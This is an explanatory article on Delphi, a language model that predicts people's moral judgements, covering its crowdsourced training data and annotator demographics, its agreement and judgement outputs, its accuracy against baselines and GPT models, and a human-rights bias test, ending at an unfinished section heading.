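# Delphi, a model of moral judgement: its agreement and judgement outputs and their use in other AI systems

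## What Delphi is and how it was trained

Delphi is a language model that predicts what people would say about the rightness or wrongness of everyday conduct. Given a short description of an action, it returns a verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". It labels "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. A team from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the University of Washington released Delphi in October 2021. Researchers have since used it in other AI systems as a ready-made source of moral knowledge. Whether it is suitable for that use depends a good deal on whose judgements it was trained on, and how.

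A language model is a program that learns the statistics of text. It contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training shifts them until the program gets good at completing passages from a huge collection of writing. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a narrower set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the wanted output. Delphi's examples mostly pair a situation with a judgement, and the judgement has two parts. The class label is one of a fixed list of categories: good, bad, or discretionary, which means that the choice is up to the person. The open-text answer is a short phrase such as "it's rude". (Delphi also takes complete moral statements, and agrees or disagrees with them.)

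Delphi's answers match the annotators' labels on roughly 93% of held-out test examples, which are kept out of training to check that the model has learned more than its training examples. The figure varies with how the question is asked.

The project belongs to descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right or wrong rather than what is right or wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with an example in *Can machines learn morality?*. "People think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive claim that a survey could check, whereas "abandoning babies is bad" is a prescriptive claim. The team built Delphi to produce descriptive claims, although its answers never include the words "people think".

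"Moral" also covers more here than in ordinary speech. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues include both moral rules and social conventions, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between them. Mowing the lawn late at night (rude), mixing bleach with ammonia (dangerous), drinking milk while lactose intolerant and driving a friend to the airport in a stolen car all get the class label "bad". A system that uses only Delphi's class label therefore cannot distinguish bad manners from a crime.

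### The Norm Bank, source by source

Delphi's fine-tuning examples make up the Commonsense Norm Bank (Norm Bank). The team built it by converting five existing datasets into one question-and-answer format: Social Chemistry, the commonsense part of the ETHICS benchmark, Moral Stories, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and Scruples. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, supplied the judgements in all five datasets, and the team did not collect new ones.

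| Source | Examples | Who wrote the situations | Where the label came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry (actions) | 971,620 | Crowdworkers, prompted by online posts, stories and advice columns | A crowdworker's rating of the action |
| Social Chemistry (statements) | 477,514 | The same crowdworkers, plus semi-automatic negation | Whether the statement is an original or a negated one |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Crowdworkers | The instruction to write a moral or an immoral action |
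| Scruples | 28,296 | Reddit users | Annotators' choice between two actions |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Authors of online posts | Crowdworkers' marks for offensive or lewd content |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Crowdworkers | Agreement among other crowdworkers |

Social Chemistry accounts for about 87% of the total. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) started from 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Another 30,000 came from ROCStories, a collection of very short everyday stories, and 12,000 from the archive of the Dear Abby advice column. Crowdworkers read a situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. They produced 292,000 rules, each joining a judgement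 to an action, as in "it's rude to run the blender at 5am".

A rule need not settle the situation that prompted it. Forbes and colleagues list four rules for "punching a friend who stole from me": it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. The workers judged the general actions in these rules, not whether this punch was justified, and Delphi learned from those general actions.

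In a second step, a worker isolated the action in each rule and rated it along several dimensions. Delphi's class label comes from the rating of how good or bad the action is. Its open-text answer comes from the wording of the rule, so the answer for "running the blender at 5am" is "it's rude". The workers also estimated how many people would agree with the judgement, how much social pressure surrounds the action and whether it is legal, and they marked whether the rule concerned morality, manners or advice. Jiang and colleagues do not list any of these among the fields used to train Delphi. Leaving out the agreement estimates seems a real loss, because knowing how contested a judgement is would be useful to any system that later has to act on it.

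The team then created more examples by writing actions in up to four forms: alone, as a question, with the original situation, and as a question with the situation. In the example Jiang and colleagues give, about changing plans for a good reason, all four forms have the same answer, "it's okay". They also varied the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat pizza") to make the model less sensitive to small differences in wording.

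The researchers used whole rules of thumb for the agree-or-disagree examples, and made false ones by flipping the judgement semi-automatically. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" is paired with the answer "yes, it's ok", and the same sentence with "wrong" in place of "okay" is paired with "no, it's ok".

The Norm Bank contains 1.7 million examples. About 1.45 million of them come from 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry, or about five examples per rule. Most of these rules were rated by just one worker each, since there are only 365,000 sets of ratings in total and some rules have many. According to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), 50 people labelled each rule in a set of 400.

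ETHICS supplied far fewer examples, but with more reliable labels. Crowdworkers wrote scenarios of one or two sentences about everyday actions, such as "I used the food with permission". Five other workers then relabelled each scenario, and it stayed in the dataset only if at least four of them agreed (*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, 2020). The scenarios also avoid divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Delphi's training includes these cases because they are uncontroversial, which makes them reliable but also rather easy. ETHICS also has longer scenarios from Reddit, but the Delphi team left those out of training. Each label is either right or wrong, and for the open-text answer the team drew a phrase from a list they had written.

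Moral Stories provides examples of actions in context. Each story has seven sentences: a norm taken from Social Chemistry, a situation, a person's intention, one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, and a consequence for each action. Crowdworkers wrote everything except the norm. Actions written to respect the norm are labelled good, and those written to break it are labelled bad. The researchers present each action in three ways (alone, with the situation, and with both the situation and the intention) and phrase each version as both a statement and a question. Each story therefore yields twelve examples, so the 144,000 examples imply about 12,000 stories.

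The Social Bias Inference Corpus consists of online posts that crowdworkers had marked for offensiveness, sexual content and implied stereotypes about social groups. The Delphi team recast each post as an act of saying or posting it, such as "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women". They labelled the act "bad" if the crowdworkers had found the post offensive or lewd, and "good" otherwise.

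The workers judged what was offensive, and Jiang and colleagues relabelled it as morally bad. They say they did this to counter racism and sexism in the rest of the data, and they acknowledge that a goal of equity guided the choice of examples for this part of the data.

Scruples, the last source, consists of pairs of actions from Reddit anecdotes, each pair labelled with the more acceptable action. Delphi learned to make such comparisons, but the team later excluded this mode from the model's intended use.

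### Who the annotators were

The annotators were mainly educated white Americans. About 87% of the Norm Bank rests on the judgements of the 137 workers who took part in Social Chemistry. Of these, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, and 55% were women. A bachelor's degree was held by 44%, and a further 36% had some college education or an associate's degree. 94% had spent ten years or more in the United States. The workers on the Social Bias Inference Corpus were 82% white. Those on Moral Stories were 77% white, and 98.5% of them lived in the United States. The original ETHICS and Scruples papers give no demographic figures.

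These are totals, and the public release of Social Chemistry does not include its annotators' demographics. For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the annotators' gender, age and income. The public files alone are not enough to check whether groups within this small pool judged differently.

The team has become more exact about whose judgements Delphi reflects. In the first preprint, *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described diverse judgements gathered regardless of age, gender or sociocultural background, while noting the focus on English-speaking cultures of the United States. In the later article, Jiang and colleagues called the annotators primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the US, and presented the model as a predictor of what US participants think.

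### From T5 to Unicorn to Delphi

Delphi was developed from T5-11B, a general language model from Google with 11 billion parameters, which treats every task as turning one piece of text into another. Four researchers, three of whom later worked on Delphi, fine-tuned T5-11B on Rainbow and called the result Unicorn. Rainbow is a group of six question-answering datasets about common sense, including physical objects, social situations and what is likely to happen next. The Delphi team then fine-tuned Unicorn on the Norm Bank. They started from Unicorn because they thought moral judgement often needs ordinary knowledge of the world. For example, seeing what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing about live wires.

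The researchers trained Delphi for up to 400,000 updates, each a small adjustment of the model's weights after a batch of sixteen examples. That many updates amounts to between four and five passes through the 1.39 million training examples. Four passes took about 72 hours on Google's specialised chips. The researchers tried several learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, and chose 0.0001. They monitored the score on a separate validation set so they could stop training before the model began to memorise the examples. Delphi generates its class label and its open-text answer as a single string of text, with each between its own pair of tags.

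Jiang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or shrink one ingredient to see what it contributed, and they describe Unicorn's contribution as minor. When they skipped Unicorn and fine-tuned T5-11B directly, agreement with annotators on the three class labels stayed at 80.4%. With the good and discretionary classes merged, agreement fell from 93.5% to 93.3%. Unicorn may matter more for queries very unlike those in the Norm Bank, but this test could not show that.

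Model size made somewhat more difference. A version built on T5-large, a smaller model in the same family, reached 80.0% on three classes and 91.5% on two.

The experiments on data used the smaller model too. It scored 86.9% with a thousandth of the training set, about 1,400 examples, and 93.2% with the full set. A thousand times more data therefore raised the score by about six percentage points. Presumably, part of the reason is that so many examples are variants of one another and that a lot of everyday morality is easy to learn once a model can process language.

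The kind of training example also mattered. The team used a list of words like "if", "when" and "from" as a rough guide to separate bare situations, such as "ignoring", from those with added context, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend during working hours". Training on the bare situations alone, about 7% of the data, gave 87.1%, while training on a random 1% that mixed bare and detailed situations gave 89.7%. Delphi's ability to change its verdict when the context changes appears to depend on training on many kinds of context.

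### Why examples and not principles

A more familiar way to give a machine ethics is to write down principles, as in Kant's categorical imperative, the Hippocratic Oath or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The Delphi team had the model learn from examples instead, for two reasons. First, rules conflict in real situations, and somebody has to weigh them. Lying to protect a loved one's feelings, for example, sets "it's wrong to lie" against "it's wrong to hurt your loved ones". Second, early attempts to build artificial intelligence from logical rules had proved brittle, whereas learning from examples had worked. In the 2022 revision, Jiang and colleagues said flatly that AI in its current form could not follow abstract directives. In the 2025 article, they made the weaker, more defensible claim that applying abstract rules to complex situations is challenging.

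The researchers' other reason was that people have not agreed on the general principles of morality, so scientists who picked some and programmed them in would be imposing their own. Learning from many people's verdicts on simple cases leaves less room for that, though the researchers concede in the 2025 article that complete neutrality may be impossible. They still chose to filter for consensus by using ETHICS, to add a corpus aimed at prejudice, and to write many of the stock phrases. These choices look sensible, but they are value judgements, and a system that uses Delphi's verdicts also adopts those judgements.

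The Delphi team looked to the American political philosopher John Rawls for a philosophical precedent. His 1951 paper, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics", proposed asking a variety of people to judge a variety of moral cases, then looking for patterns their judgements share. A philosopher would state these patterns as general principles, which Rawls called explications, and extend them to new cases. Rawls never carried this out, and it would hardly have been feasible in 1951. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he corrected the method because people can share prejudices as well as sound judgements. So sometimes one revises a principle because it clashes with firm judgements about cases, and sometimes one rejects a common judgement because it offends against justice. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium, and the method is now standard in moral philosophy.

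The comparison fits the first half of the 1951 procedure well, because crowdsourcing supplies the judgements and the network finds the patterns. The second half is missing, because Delphi's patterns are stored in 11 billion parameters and nobody has stated them as principles that a person could inspect or dispute. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium, and offer it as a foundation for systems that might.

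### Versions and availability

The project has three main publications, which differ enough that it matters which one a later paper relied on. Jiang and nine colleagues posted the first, the preprint *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*, in October 2021. It used all five data sources, presented comparison of two actions as a third mode, and opened with the question of what it would take to teach a machine to behave ethically. A web page where anyone could put questions to the model accompanied the preprint.

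The 2022 revision took the title *Can machines learn morality?* and had fifteen authors, including the philosopher Regina Rini. It moved the comparison mode to an appendix, explained how the work drew on Rawls and replied to critics. It also added tests of Delphi as a component of other systems and introduced Delphi+, a version with extra training on queries from the public.

The peer-reviewed article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It added Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi's judgements with written moral rules, and comparisons with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's later language models.

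The article calls Delphi open-source and describes the code, the models and the Norm Bank as publicly available, but the terms of access differ. Anyone can download the training and evaluation code for free from GitHub. To get the Norm Bank, researchers must fill in a request form with information about themselves, and they may use it only for research. On the front page of the code repository, titled *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues ask people to email the lead author, Liwei Jiang, if they want the trained models or want to send queries to a running copy.

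## Agreement outputs and judgement outputs

Delphi uses one set of weights to produce both agreement and judgement outputs, and users have no setting for choosing between them. In training, all examples of both kinds began with the same prefix, the term "moral_single" in brackets, so the model selects the kind of output based only on the form of the input. It gives an agreement output for a complete moral statement, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", and a judgement output for a described action or a question about one.

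Jiang and colleagues tried separate prefixes in preliminary experiments and got similar results. They still treat agreement and judgement as separate tasks because the labels differ in both wording and meaning, with "bad" applying to an action and "disagree" to an opinion about an action.

In the 2021 preprint, Jiang and colleagues call the agreement task "yes/no QA" and the judgement task "free-form QA" (QA is short for question answering). They changed "QA" to "mode" in the 2022 revision but kept the older names on the front page of the code repository. Despite its name, the yes/no task takes only statements. Yes-or-no questions are free-form inputs. For example, the correct answer in the Norm Bank to "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?" is "it's okay", not "yes".

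### One action, four inputs

One rule of thumb in the Norm Bank is "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend". The table shows the same action in four forms, with the answer Delphi should give to each.

| Input | Kind of output | Class label | Open-text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning down trips you don't want to attend | Judgement | Discretionary | It's okay |
| Is turning down trips you don't want to attend ok? | Judgement | Discretionary | It's okay |
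| It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend | Agreement | Agree | Yes, it's ok |
| It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend | Agreement | Disagree | No, it's ok |

The two statements and their open-text answers are examples from Jiang and colleagues. The first two rows show the same action converted by their method, assuming that the crowdworker who rated it considered it a matter of personal choice.

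All four answers express the same opinion, but the agreement label can't be interpreted without the statement. In the third row, "agree" indicates approval of the action, but it would indicate disapproval if the statement began with "it's wrong". A host system that stores the label therefore has to store the statement too, or else use the second half of the open-text answer, which repeats the judgement in full.

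Delphi answers a question by judging the action, whether the question asks if the action is good or bad. It answers "It's good" to "Is going out and have fun every once in a while a bad behavior?" and "You shouldn't" to "Is getting too close to a skunk when you see it bad?". A program that interpreted "good" as "yes" would wrongly classify going out and having fun as bad behavior.

The class labels of judgement outputs are numbers: 1 for good, 0 for discretionary and −1 for bad. For Delphi+, the version with extra training on public queries, the team changed these to 2, 1 and 0 so that each label would be a single token, the unit of text that a language model processes. A pilot study found that this made no difference to performance. However, the public demonstration had switched to Delphi+ by the time of the 2022 revision, and a host system written for the old labels would treat 0 as discretionary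 when it now means bad.

The format allows the class label and the open-text answer to disagree. In the 2021 preprint, Jiang and colleagues list "running a red light if you are in a hurry" and "stealing money if you are bored", both with the label "bad" and the text "It's okay". The label is the sensible answer in these cases, but the text is more sensible for "wearing a pajama to a pajama party", which has the label "bad" and the text "It's expected". Neither output is always safer to use, but a host system that reads both can at least treat a mismatch as a warning.

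### How the training examples differ

The Norm Bank has 477,514 agreement examples and 1,164,810 judgement examples. After the team set some aside for validation and testing, 398,468 and 966,196 remained for training, or about 2.4 judgement examples for every agreement example. The agreement examples all come from the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry, while the judgement examples come from four sources.

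The agreement examples had to include statements that Delphi should reject, but crowdworkers had written only rules they believed in. The researchers therefore reversed the rules using heuristics, which they call automatic in the preprint and semi-automatic in the later versions. The heuristics change the judgement but not the action, so "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" becomes "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

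Jiang and colleagues describe the label as showing whether general society agrees with the statement. In practice, "agree" means that one crowdworker wrote the statement, and "disagree" means that the heuristics reversed what a crowdworker wrote. The team did not ask anyone whether they disagreed with the reversed statement.

This works well for one-sided rules, which most everyday rules probably are, but less well for rules that reasonable people would dispute. The random sample of training examples that the researchers used to test GPT-3 includes "it's always good to follow someone's advice" and "you should always accept when your friend wants to help you out". Both are labelled "agree", as is a rule that friends should always say the other person looks good, even if it is a lie. Agreement examples have no middle label for a rule that holds only some of the time, so Delphi has to output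 either agreement or disagreement.

The judgement examples have that middle label and more context. One story in the Norm Bank begins with "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags". A second version adds the situation: Mike failed a big test at school and is frustrated. A third adds his intention: he wants to release his frustrations physically. Each version also appears as a question, and the answer to all six is "it's fine". The model learns from examples like this one that extra detail often doesn't change the judgement, and it has to learn from other examples when it does.

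The questions were generated from templates, and some are clumsy. For example, "I used the food with permission" became "Is I used the food with permission a good behavior?". Some labels are also wrong. The random sample of thirty judgement examples includes "is being grateful for a gift acceptable from a moral perspective?", with the answer "It's bad". A model that had learned ordinary morality perfectly would be marked wrong on a test question like that.

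### The comparison mode

Delphi has a third mode, which compares two actions. The researchers trained all three modes together, using 23,596 pairs of actions from the Scruples dataset for this one. It has its own prefix ("moral_pair"), and tags mark where each action begins and ends. It outputs only the number of the more acceptable action. Scruples annotators had picked the less ethical action in each pair, so the researchers reversed the labels.

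In one example, "going to bed earlier than my roommate" is more acceptable than "not being honest to my parents about university". The model itself correctly rates speaking loudly in a park as more acceptable than speaking loudly in a library, but wrongly rates eating meat that expired a week ago as more acceptable than eating meat that expired three days ago.

The comparison mode matched the annotators on 77.8% of validation pairs, compared with 51.8% for always giving the more common answer. Jiang and colleagues do not elaborate on why comparison is outside Delphi's intended use. An obvious weakness is that the mode always ranks one action above the other, even when both are terrible or both are harmless. It had by far the fewest training examples and the lowest score on a two-way choice. The 2025 article mentions the mode only briefly.

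### Scores on the Norm Bank

Jiang and colleagues measured Delphi's answers in four ways. The figures below are for the validation set, and the test set figures are within one percentage point of these.

| Measure | Judgement output | Agreement output |
|---|---|---|
| Class label, three classes | 80.4% | n/a |
| Class label, two classes | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| Open-text answer, automatic check | 94.6% | 98.1% |
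| Open-text answer, human rating | 91.2% | 94.3% |

The three-class score measures how often Delphi's label of good, discretionary or bad matches the annotator's. For the two-class score, the researchers merged good with discretionary because the line between them is vague. For example, "eating apples" is a good thing to do, but Delphi labels it discretionary because nobody gets much moral credit for it. Agreement outputs already have only two labels.

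Delphi gives the wrong label to 19.6% of judgement examples on three classes, but to only 6.5% on two, when good and discretionary are merged. The other 13.1 percentage points must be confusions between good and discretionary, so about two thirds of the mistakes are of this milder kind. Roughly 66% of the examples are either good or discretionary, and Delphi picks the wrong one of the two in about a fifth of them. These confusions matter for a host system designed to encourage good actions, but not for one designed only to avoid bad actions.

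To check open-text answers automatically, the researchers sorted about 1,000 common phrases into positive and negative ones. These phrases cover about 98% of the open-text answers in the Norm Bank. Delphi's phrase counts as correct if it and the annotator's phrase are both positive or both negative, so "you should" matches "it's good". For an agreement output, the "yes" or "no" must also match.

This test is lenient because it does not check whether the phrase suits the action. Delphi outputs "It's rude" for mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour, which would pass because "rude" and "wrong" are both negative. The score of 94.6% is therefore evidence that Delphi's phrases are usually positive or negative when they should be, but not that Delphi can distinguish rudeness from theft.

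Human raters could be stricter about this and more flexible about wording. Several answers to one question can be acceptable. In the 2021 preprint, Jiang and colleagues note that "it's wrong", "it's disgusting" and "it's illegal" are all acceptable answers about marrying one's own mother. The researchers took 1,000 examples of each kind and asked three crowdworkers whether Delphi's phrase was plausible. The majority found it plausible in 91.2% of the judgement examples and 94.3% of the agreement examples.

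The average of those two human ratings is 92.75%, which Jiang and colleagues round to 92.8% in the introduction of the 2025 article. This is the rate at which new raters found Delphi's phrases plausible, although they describe it there as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels. The average gives both kinds of output equal weight, even though the Norm Bank has far more judgement examples. Weighting by the number of validation examples would give 92.1%.

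By coincidence, 92.1% is also the headline figure in the 2021 preprint, where it is the human rating for judgement outputs alone. The preprint also gives an overall score of 95.2%, a weighted average of the class-label scores for all three modes. The project has therefore had three headline figures, all correct but each for a different quantity, and a reference to Delphi's "accuracy" in a later paper could be to any of them.

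### Correcting for the easy part

Raw scores overstate a model's ability when one label is much more common than the others. The majority baseline is the accuracy of a program that gives every example the most common label. For the judgement examples, it is 40.6% with three classes and 66.1% with two. For the agreement examples, it is 50.0%, because half of them are originals and half are reversed.

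To correct for them, one can ask how much of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score the model covers:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

For the judgement output, this is (80.4 − 40.6) / (100 − 40.6), or 67%, on three classes and (93.5 − 66.1) / (100 − 66.1), or 81%, on two classes. For the agreement output, it is (98.0 − 50.0) / (100 − 50.0), or 96%.

| Output | Raw score | Baseline | Corrected score |
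|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, three classes | 80.4% | 40.6% | 67% |
| Judgement, two classes | 93.5% | 66.1% | 81% |
| Agreement | 98.0% | 50.0% | 96% |

On two classes, the correction widens the gap between the two outputs' scores from 4.5 to 15 percentage points. The comparison mode scores 54%.

Delphi probably does better on the agreement test because the test is easier, not because Delphi understands moral statements better than actions. The way the team built the test suggests several reasons it is easier.

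One explanation is that the input already contains a judgement, so Delphi only has to determine whether it fits the action. The reversed sentences often sound absurd. Few people would write "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and a model trained on a lot of text can detect that without much moral knowledge. The heuristics may also produce certain phrases more often than crowdworkers do, which would give the model another clue to the label. A simple test would be to hide the action and measure how often the judgement alone predicts the label.

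The agreement labels are also cleaner. Each one records whether a sentence is original or reversed, so the labels are consistent even where people disagree about the moral question. The label for most judgement examples is one crowdworker's rating, and another worker might well have chosen differently. No model can match such ratings perfectly, because they depend partly on the rater's mood or temperament. The agreement inputs are single general rules, while many judgement inputs add a situation or an intention that may or may not matter.

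The results for smaller models fit this explanation. The version built on T5-large, a much smaller model, scored 2.0 percentage points lower than Delphi on two-class judgement but only 0.6 points lower on agreement, at 97.4%. The small gap on agreement suggests that the task is not very hard.

Human raters saw less of a difference between the outputs. They accepted 94.3% of the agreement answers, although 98.1% had passed the automatic check. Some of the answers they rejected may have reproduced a label that the raters thought was wrong, such as agreement with a rule that is too sweeping. The 98.1% is best read as the rate at which Delphi can tell an original rule from a reversed one, and the human rating is closer to what the developers of a host system would want to know.

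### Questions from outside the Norm Bank

All these scores are for examples that resemble the training data. For the 2021 preprint, Jiang and colleagues also put together a harder test of 2,160 questions and actions. They took some from logs of the demonstration from before its public release, and collected others by asking crowdworkers what they would like to ask an AI system about morality.

On this test Delphi scored 84.3% on two-class judgement, and human raters accepted 80.6% of its phrases. The researchers matched the mix of labels to that of the Norm Bank, so the baseline of 66.1% should still apply. With that baseline, the corrected score is 54%, down from 81%.

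Even that may slightly overstate Delphi's performance. To create the answer key, the team collected Delphi's answers and had crowdworkers rate them. The team kept the answers that the raters accepted and corrected the rest itself, so where two answers were defensible, Delphi's was counted as correct.

In a second test, the researchers examined how Delphi handles context. They wrote 259 situations by starting with a simple action and adding or changing details, such as "mowing the lawn at night" and then doing so "if you live in the middle of nowhere". Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly. In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues add that whenever a new detail moved people's judgement, Delphi's moved in the same direction. Direction and size both matched in 74.5% of cases. These results are more encouraging than the overall score for a host system that deals with concrete situations, because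 they show that Delphi's verdict responds to the details.

Both tests cover only judgement outputs. The hard test set left out statements, so there is no equivalent of the 98% figure for agreement on the kind of claims that members of the public would type in. The closest test used human rights statements that the researchers generated from templates.

### The comparison with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

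To find out whether a general language model would learn the same knowledge without special training, the team compared Delphi mainly with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. Much stronger models have since replaced all the ones in the comparison, but papers still repeat the figures.

The researchers tested GPT-3 in two ways. In the few-shot tests, they put 3 or 30 solved examples from the Norm Bank into the prompt (30 was the most that would fit), followed by a new one for the model to complete. In the zero-shot test, the prompt had no solved examples. The researchers made a version of each action's text for every possible label by adding a sentence such as "This action is good/ethical/moral/etc.", then used the label from the version to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability.

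| Model | Judgement, class label (two classes) | Agreement, class label | Average | Judgement, human rating | Agreement, human rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 93.5% | 98.0% | 95.8% | 91.2% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 68.9% | 82.2% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-3, 3 examples | 67.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 77.2% | 73.1% | 75.2% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 52.3% | 68.1% | 60.2% | n/a | n/a | n/a |

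The 2022 and 2025 versions of the paper both compare Delphi's 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3 given no examples. As the table shows, Delphi's figure is an average of human ratings, while GPT-3's is an average of class-label scores, because GPT-3 produced no phrases in this test for people to rate. Delphi's average on class labels is 95.8%, so comparing both models on class labels would make the gap slightly wider.

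The mismatch exaggerates how much GPT-3 gained from examples. Its published score rises from 60.2% with no examples to 82.8% with thirty, a gain of more than 22 percentage points. On class labels alone, it rises to 75.6%, a gain of about 15 points. The other 7 or so points come from the switch to human ratings.

With thirty examples, GPT-3's labels for judgement matched the annotators' only 68.9% of the time, barely above the baseline of 66.1%, yet human raters accepted 83.9% of its phrases. Presumably many of its answers were reasonable but differed from the one in the Norm Bank. Asked "Should you have goals for your life?", GPT-3 answered "You should" and Delphi answered "It's good", and both answers seem reasonable. Delphi was trained on more than a million examples of how Norm Bank annotators tend to answer, while GPT-3 had seen thirty, at least one of them wrong. Delphi's lead on judgement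 is 24.6 percentage points on class labels and 7.3 on human ratings. The smaller figure seems the fairer estimate of the difference in moral knowledge, and the rest of the gap is largely due to Delphi's familiarity with the dataset.

The same pattern is stronger on the hard test set, where Delphi led GPT-3 with thirty examples by 28.7 points on class labels (84.3% to 55.6%) but by only 4.8 points on human ratings (80.6% to 75.8%). On the 259 situations with added context, the papers report a lead of 16.1 points over GPT-3 with thirty examples. GPT-3 did better on these situations with three examples, and Delphi led that version by 13.3 points.

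GPT-3 had particular trouble with agreement answers, whose two parts must be consistent. With three examples in the prompt, it chose correctly between agreeing and disagreeing 74.5% of the time, but only 56.2% of its written answers passed the automatic check. Even with thirty examples, it responded to the statement "You shouldn't use PTO [paid time off] every week" with "Yes, you should", which agrees with the statement and then contradicts it. Delphi answered "Yes, you shouldn't", which is odd English but consistent.

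In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues add scores of 79.4% for GPT-3.5 and 79.5% for GPT-4, both tested without examples. In the running text, they call these figures and the earlier ones "accuracy" without distinguishing class labels from human ratings, so the gap of about 13 points between GPT-4 and Delphi is only approximate. They conclude that general training and alignment do not fully equip a model to predict people's moral judgements. That is fair if the emphasis is on "fully". But GPT-3 gained 15 points from thirty examples and GPT-4 had none, so some of GPT-4's shortfall may also come from unfamiliarity with how the Norm Bank's annotators answer.

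### What each output offers a host system

To get an agreement output, the host system must supply a norm that already contains a judgement, which Delphi then accepts or rejects. This suits a system that already has candidate rules, written by people or by another model, and needs to filter out those that most annotators would find strange. It is less convenient for a system that has an action and needs a judgement of it. Such a system could build the statements itself and submit both "it's okay to do this" and "it's wrong to do this". If Delphi accepted both or rejected both, the host should not rely on the answer.

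A judgement output is a graded verdict on an action, and the host does not need to propose an opinion first. This makes it the more natural choice for sorting through many possible actions or sentences. The host can use either the three class labels or the scores the model gives them before selecting one. In an experiment on story writing, Jiang and colleagues subtracted the score for "bad" from the score for "good" to get a single number for each candidate.

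A single number that combines Delphi's scores for "good", "discretionary" and "bad" reflects how strongly the model favours one label over another. It does not directly measure how serious the action is. Mowing the lawn late at night and driving a friend to the airport while drunk are both "bad", but the first could get the more extreme number if the training examples about noise were more consistent than those about drunk driving. A number near zero can mean either that the model rates the action as almost certainly discretionary or that it is split evenly between good and bad. A host system should go ahead in the first case and stop in the second, but it can only tell them apart if it keeps all three scores.

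## Where the outputs go wrong

A developer cannot tell from Delphi's average scores which answers are wrong or whom the errors affect. Both matter in a host system, because it will repeat a mistake whenever the same input comes up. The most detailed evidence on agreement outputs comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of whether Delphi affirms the same rights for everyone.

### The human-rights test

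The researchers wrote 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "women have the right to equal pay". They made a version of each statement for each of 213 identities, including "homeless people" and "people from North Korea", which gave 8,094 statements. Delphi should agree with the statements that describe a right and disagree with those that describe a violation, such as being held in slavery.

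The researchers counted every wrong answer as evidence of bias. They acknowledge in a footnote that some of these errors may have come from failures in language understanding rather than bias, but they had no good way to tell which.

Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.30% of the statements, or about 105. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the error rate fell to 0.19%, or about 15 statements. Both rates are lower than the 2% error rate for agreement outputs on the Norm Bank.

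The published breakdown by type of identity gives only percentages, so the counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit those percentages and add up to the overall totals. The last two columns are for Delphi+, the version with extra training on public queries.

| Type of identity | Delphi's error rate, "have" | Delphi, "have" | Delphi, "should have" | Delphi+, "have" | Delphi+, "should have" |
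|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | 1.81% | 46 | 4 | 28 | 2 |
| Socio-economic status | 6.07% | 30 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Nationality | 0.97% | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.63% | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Disability | 0.39% | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Politics | 1.05% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Religion | 0.22% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Appearance | 0.20% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
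| Gender, sexual orientation, personality | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.30% | 105 | 15 | 55 | 11 |

Delphi's error rate is by far the highest for socio-economic status, at about one statement in sixteen, and poor, homeless and lower-class people are the most affected. Country of origin has the most errors in total because it covers the most identities. The countries affected include North Korea, Iran, China and Pakistan.

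Delphi also denied some rights to wealthy, upper-class, able-bodied and beautiful people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers seldom mention such traits except to criticise privilege, so the words may have picked up a negative association. This explanation is plausible for the wealthy, but the whole error rate for appearance comes from a single statement, which is too little evidence of a pattern to explain.

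If a chatbot discarded every draft sentence that Delphi disagreed with, it would sometimes discard a correct sentence about the rights of homeless people, but almost never one about the rights of women. The overall error rate of 1.3% would look acceptable to the developer, but people asking about homelessness would get noticeably worse answers.

### Facts and norms

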